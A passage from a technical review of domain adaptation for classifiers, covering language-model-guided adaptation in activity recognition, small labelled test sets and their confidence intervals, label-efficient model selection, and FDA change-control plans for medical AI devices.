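Tang then tried keeping the correction only if the estimate was within ten points of the model's accuracy on held-out training windows. This rule rejected 95.2% of the failures and kept 85.2% of the recovered changes. Accuracy averaged 0.831 in the cases it kept and 0.275 in those it rejected. But failures outnumbered recoveries roughly five to one, so these percentages imply that about a fifth of the corrections it kept were failures. Tang presents the rule as exploratory, and it would need testing on new people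 before use in a product.

### Language models that choose the adaptation

If no method suits every target, software could choose one for each user. In *SenseAgent*, a large language model reads a short report of label-free statistics, such as the classifier's confidence and how consistent the direction of gravity is, but never receives the motion signals. It proposes leaving the classifier alone, describing the motion relative to gravity, or handling still and moving windows separately. A fixed rule then checks the proposal.

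The scores are macro-F1, averaged over all new users, devices and positions in four activity datasets:

| Dataset | No adaptation | Always the gravity route | Route chosen for each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2 | 0.309 | 0.425 | 0.413 |
| TNDA | 0.524 | 0.598 | 0.593 |
| Feng | 0.774 | 0.576 | 0.772 |
| HHAR | 0.740 | 0.702 | 0.740 |

The gravity route is the best choice on two datasets and harmful on the other two. Feng's training data already cover eight body positions, which probably leaves little for gravity to correct. Deciding for each target whether to use the gravity route lost about a point on the datasets where it helps and avoided nearly all the harm on the other two.

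Much of the system's safety comes from the fixed rule. On Feng, it overrode the language model's gravity proposal in 93.7% of runs, and the score fell to 0.576 without it. But a version with hand-written rules in place of the language model gained only 0.003 on average over no adaptation, compared with 0.027 for the full system and 0.041 for the best possible choice of routes. Using a stronger language model changed little. The result was still worse than no adaptation in about a quarter of the runs on TNDA.

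To build the system's reliability checks, the developers hold out one source domain at a time, treat it as a new target, and record which statistics accompany an improvement. This assumes that new shifts resemble the differences among the source domains, which is one way to supply the assumption that Garg's theorem requires.

CSI-Agent, by the same researchers, decides separately for each activity and needs at least one labelled example of each. It averaged a macro-F1 of 0.489 over five tests covering new devices, users and rooms, compared with 0.323 for the best competing method. The competitors' scores varied greatly, and one method scored 0.473 in new rooms in one dataset and 0.004 in new rooms in another. A version of CSI-Agent without the language model still reached 0.460, so most of its lead comes from its signal processing.

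### A small labelled test

Local labels give the only direct evidence of accuracy, and the number needed follows from ordinary statistics. If a model gets 90% of n randomly chosen local cases right, its true accuracy lies in roughly these 95% intervals:

| Labelled cases | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70–97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79–96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83–94% |
| 400 | 360 | 87–93% |
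| 1,000 | 900 | 88–92% |

Twenty cases are enough to detect a failure as severe as the retinal model missing all 457 diseased eyes, but not a five-point drop. Only diseased cases count towards sensitivity, so at eight cancers per 1,000 women, a screening programme would need about 12,500 women to collect 100 cancers. It can reach 100 sooner by adding confirmed cancers from elsewhere, but only if those images come from the new type of machine.

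Comparing an adapted model with the old one takes fewer cases than measuring either precisely, because only the cases on which they differ matter. Even so, 100 cases may be too few. If the adapted model corrects 12 of the old one's mistakes and makes four new ones, the difference could still be due to chance, since two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

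Labels can also help to choose among candidates. In their eleven-transfer study, Xiong and colleagues labelled a random handful of target scans and kept the model that did best on them:

| Basis for the choice | Brain MRI, five transfers | Chest X-ray and retina, six transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 labelled scans, or 1% of the images | 79.0% | 71.3% |
| 25 labelled scans, or 5% of the images | 84.6% | 75.3% |
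| Best single score in each transfer | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| Average of the models picked by all scores | 87.6% | 70.1% |
| All target labels | 92.5% | 77.9% |

Five scans were too few to be useful. On the brain scans, choosing a model with 25 labels worked slightly worse than choosing with the best single score, though nobody would know in advance which score is best. Labels helped more in the other transfers, where 5% of a collection can mean hundreds of images.

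Choosing carefully which cases to label reduces the number of labels needed to pick a model. If every candidate gives the same answer for a scan, labelling it can't help to choose between them. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces CODA, a method that first uses the candidates' combined predictions to estimate how likely each candidate is to be the best. It then asks an expert to label the case that should narrow the choice most, updates the estimates, and repeats. On 26 image and text tasks, it found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time.

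The cases used to choose a model should not also be used to test it. If 20 models are all truly 80% accurate and make independent mistakes, the best score on 25 cases will typically be about 93%. CODA's cases are also unsuitable for testing because it selects cases where the models disagree, so they aren't a random sample of the clinic's work.

It makes sense for a clinic to set aside a random test sample before training on its target labels, because if it trains on all of them, it has no way to find out whether the result is safe to use. Musgrave's group argues instead that any available target labels should go into training. Training on labels can add accuracy, as the 186 labelled street scenes did for Englert and colleagues.

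### US rules on planned updates

Changing a model in a medical device can also require a regulator's permission. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a manufacturer can submit a change control plan with its application for the device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, which covers the December 2024 version, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact.

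*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that once the FDA has authorised the device, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each. Some other changes still need one. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance documents are not legally enforceable.

A manufacturer could probably describe in advance a plan to set a new threshold for each new scanner and run a labelled local test before use. Test-time adaptation is harder to fit into such a plan, because a model that updates itself on every batch reaches the next patient in a form that nobody has tested. The plan would probably have to limit how far the model can change and state when it must return to a tested version.
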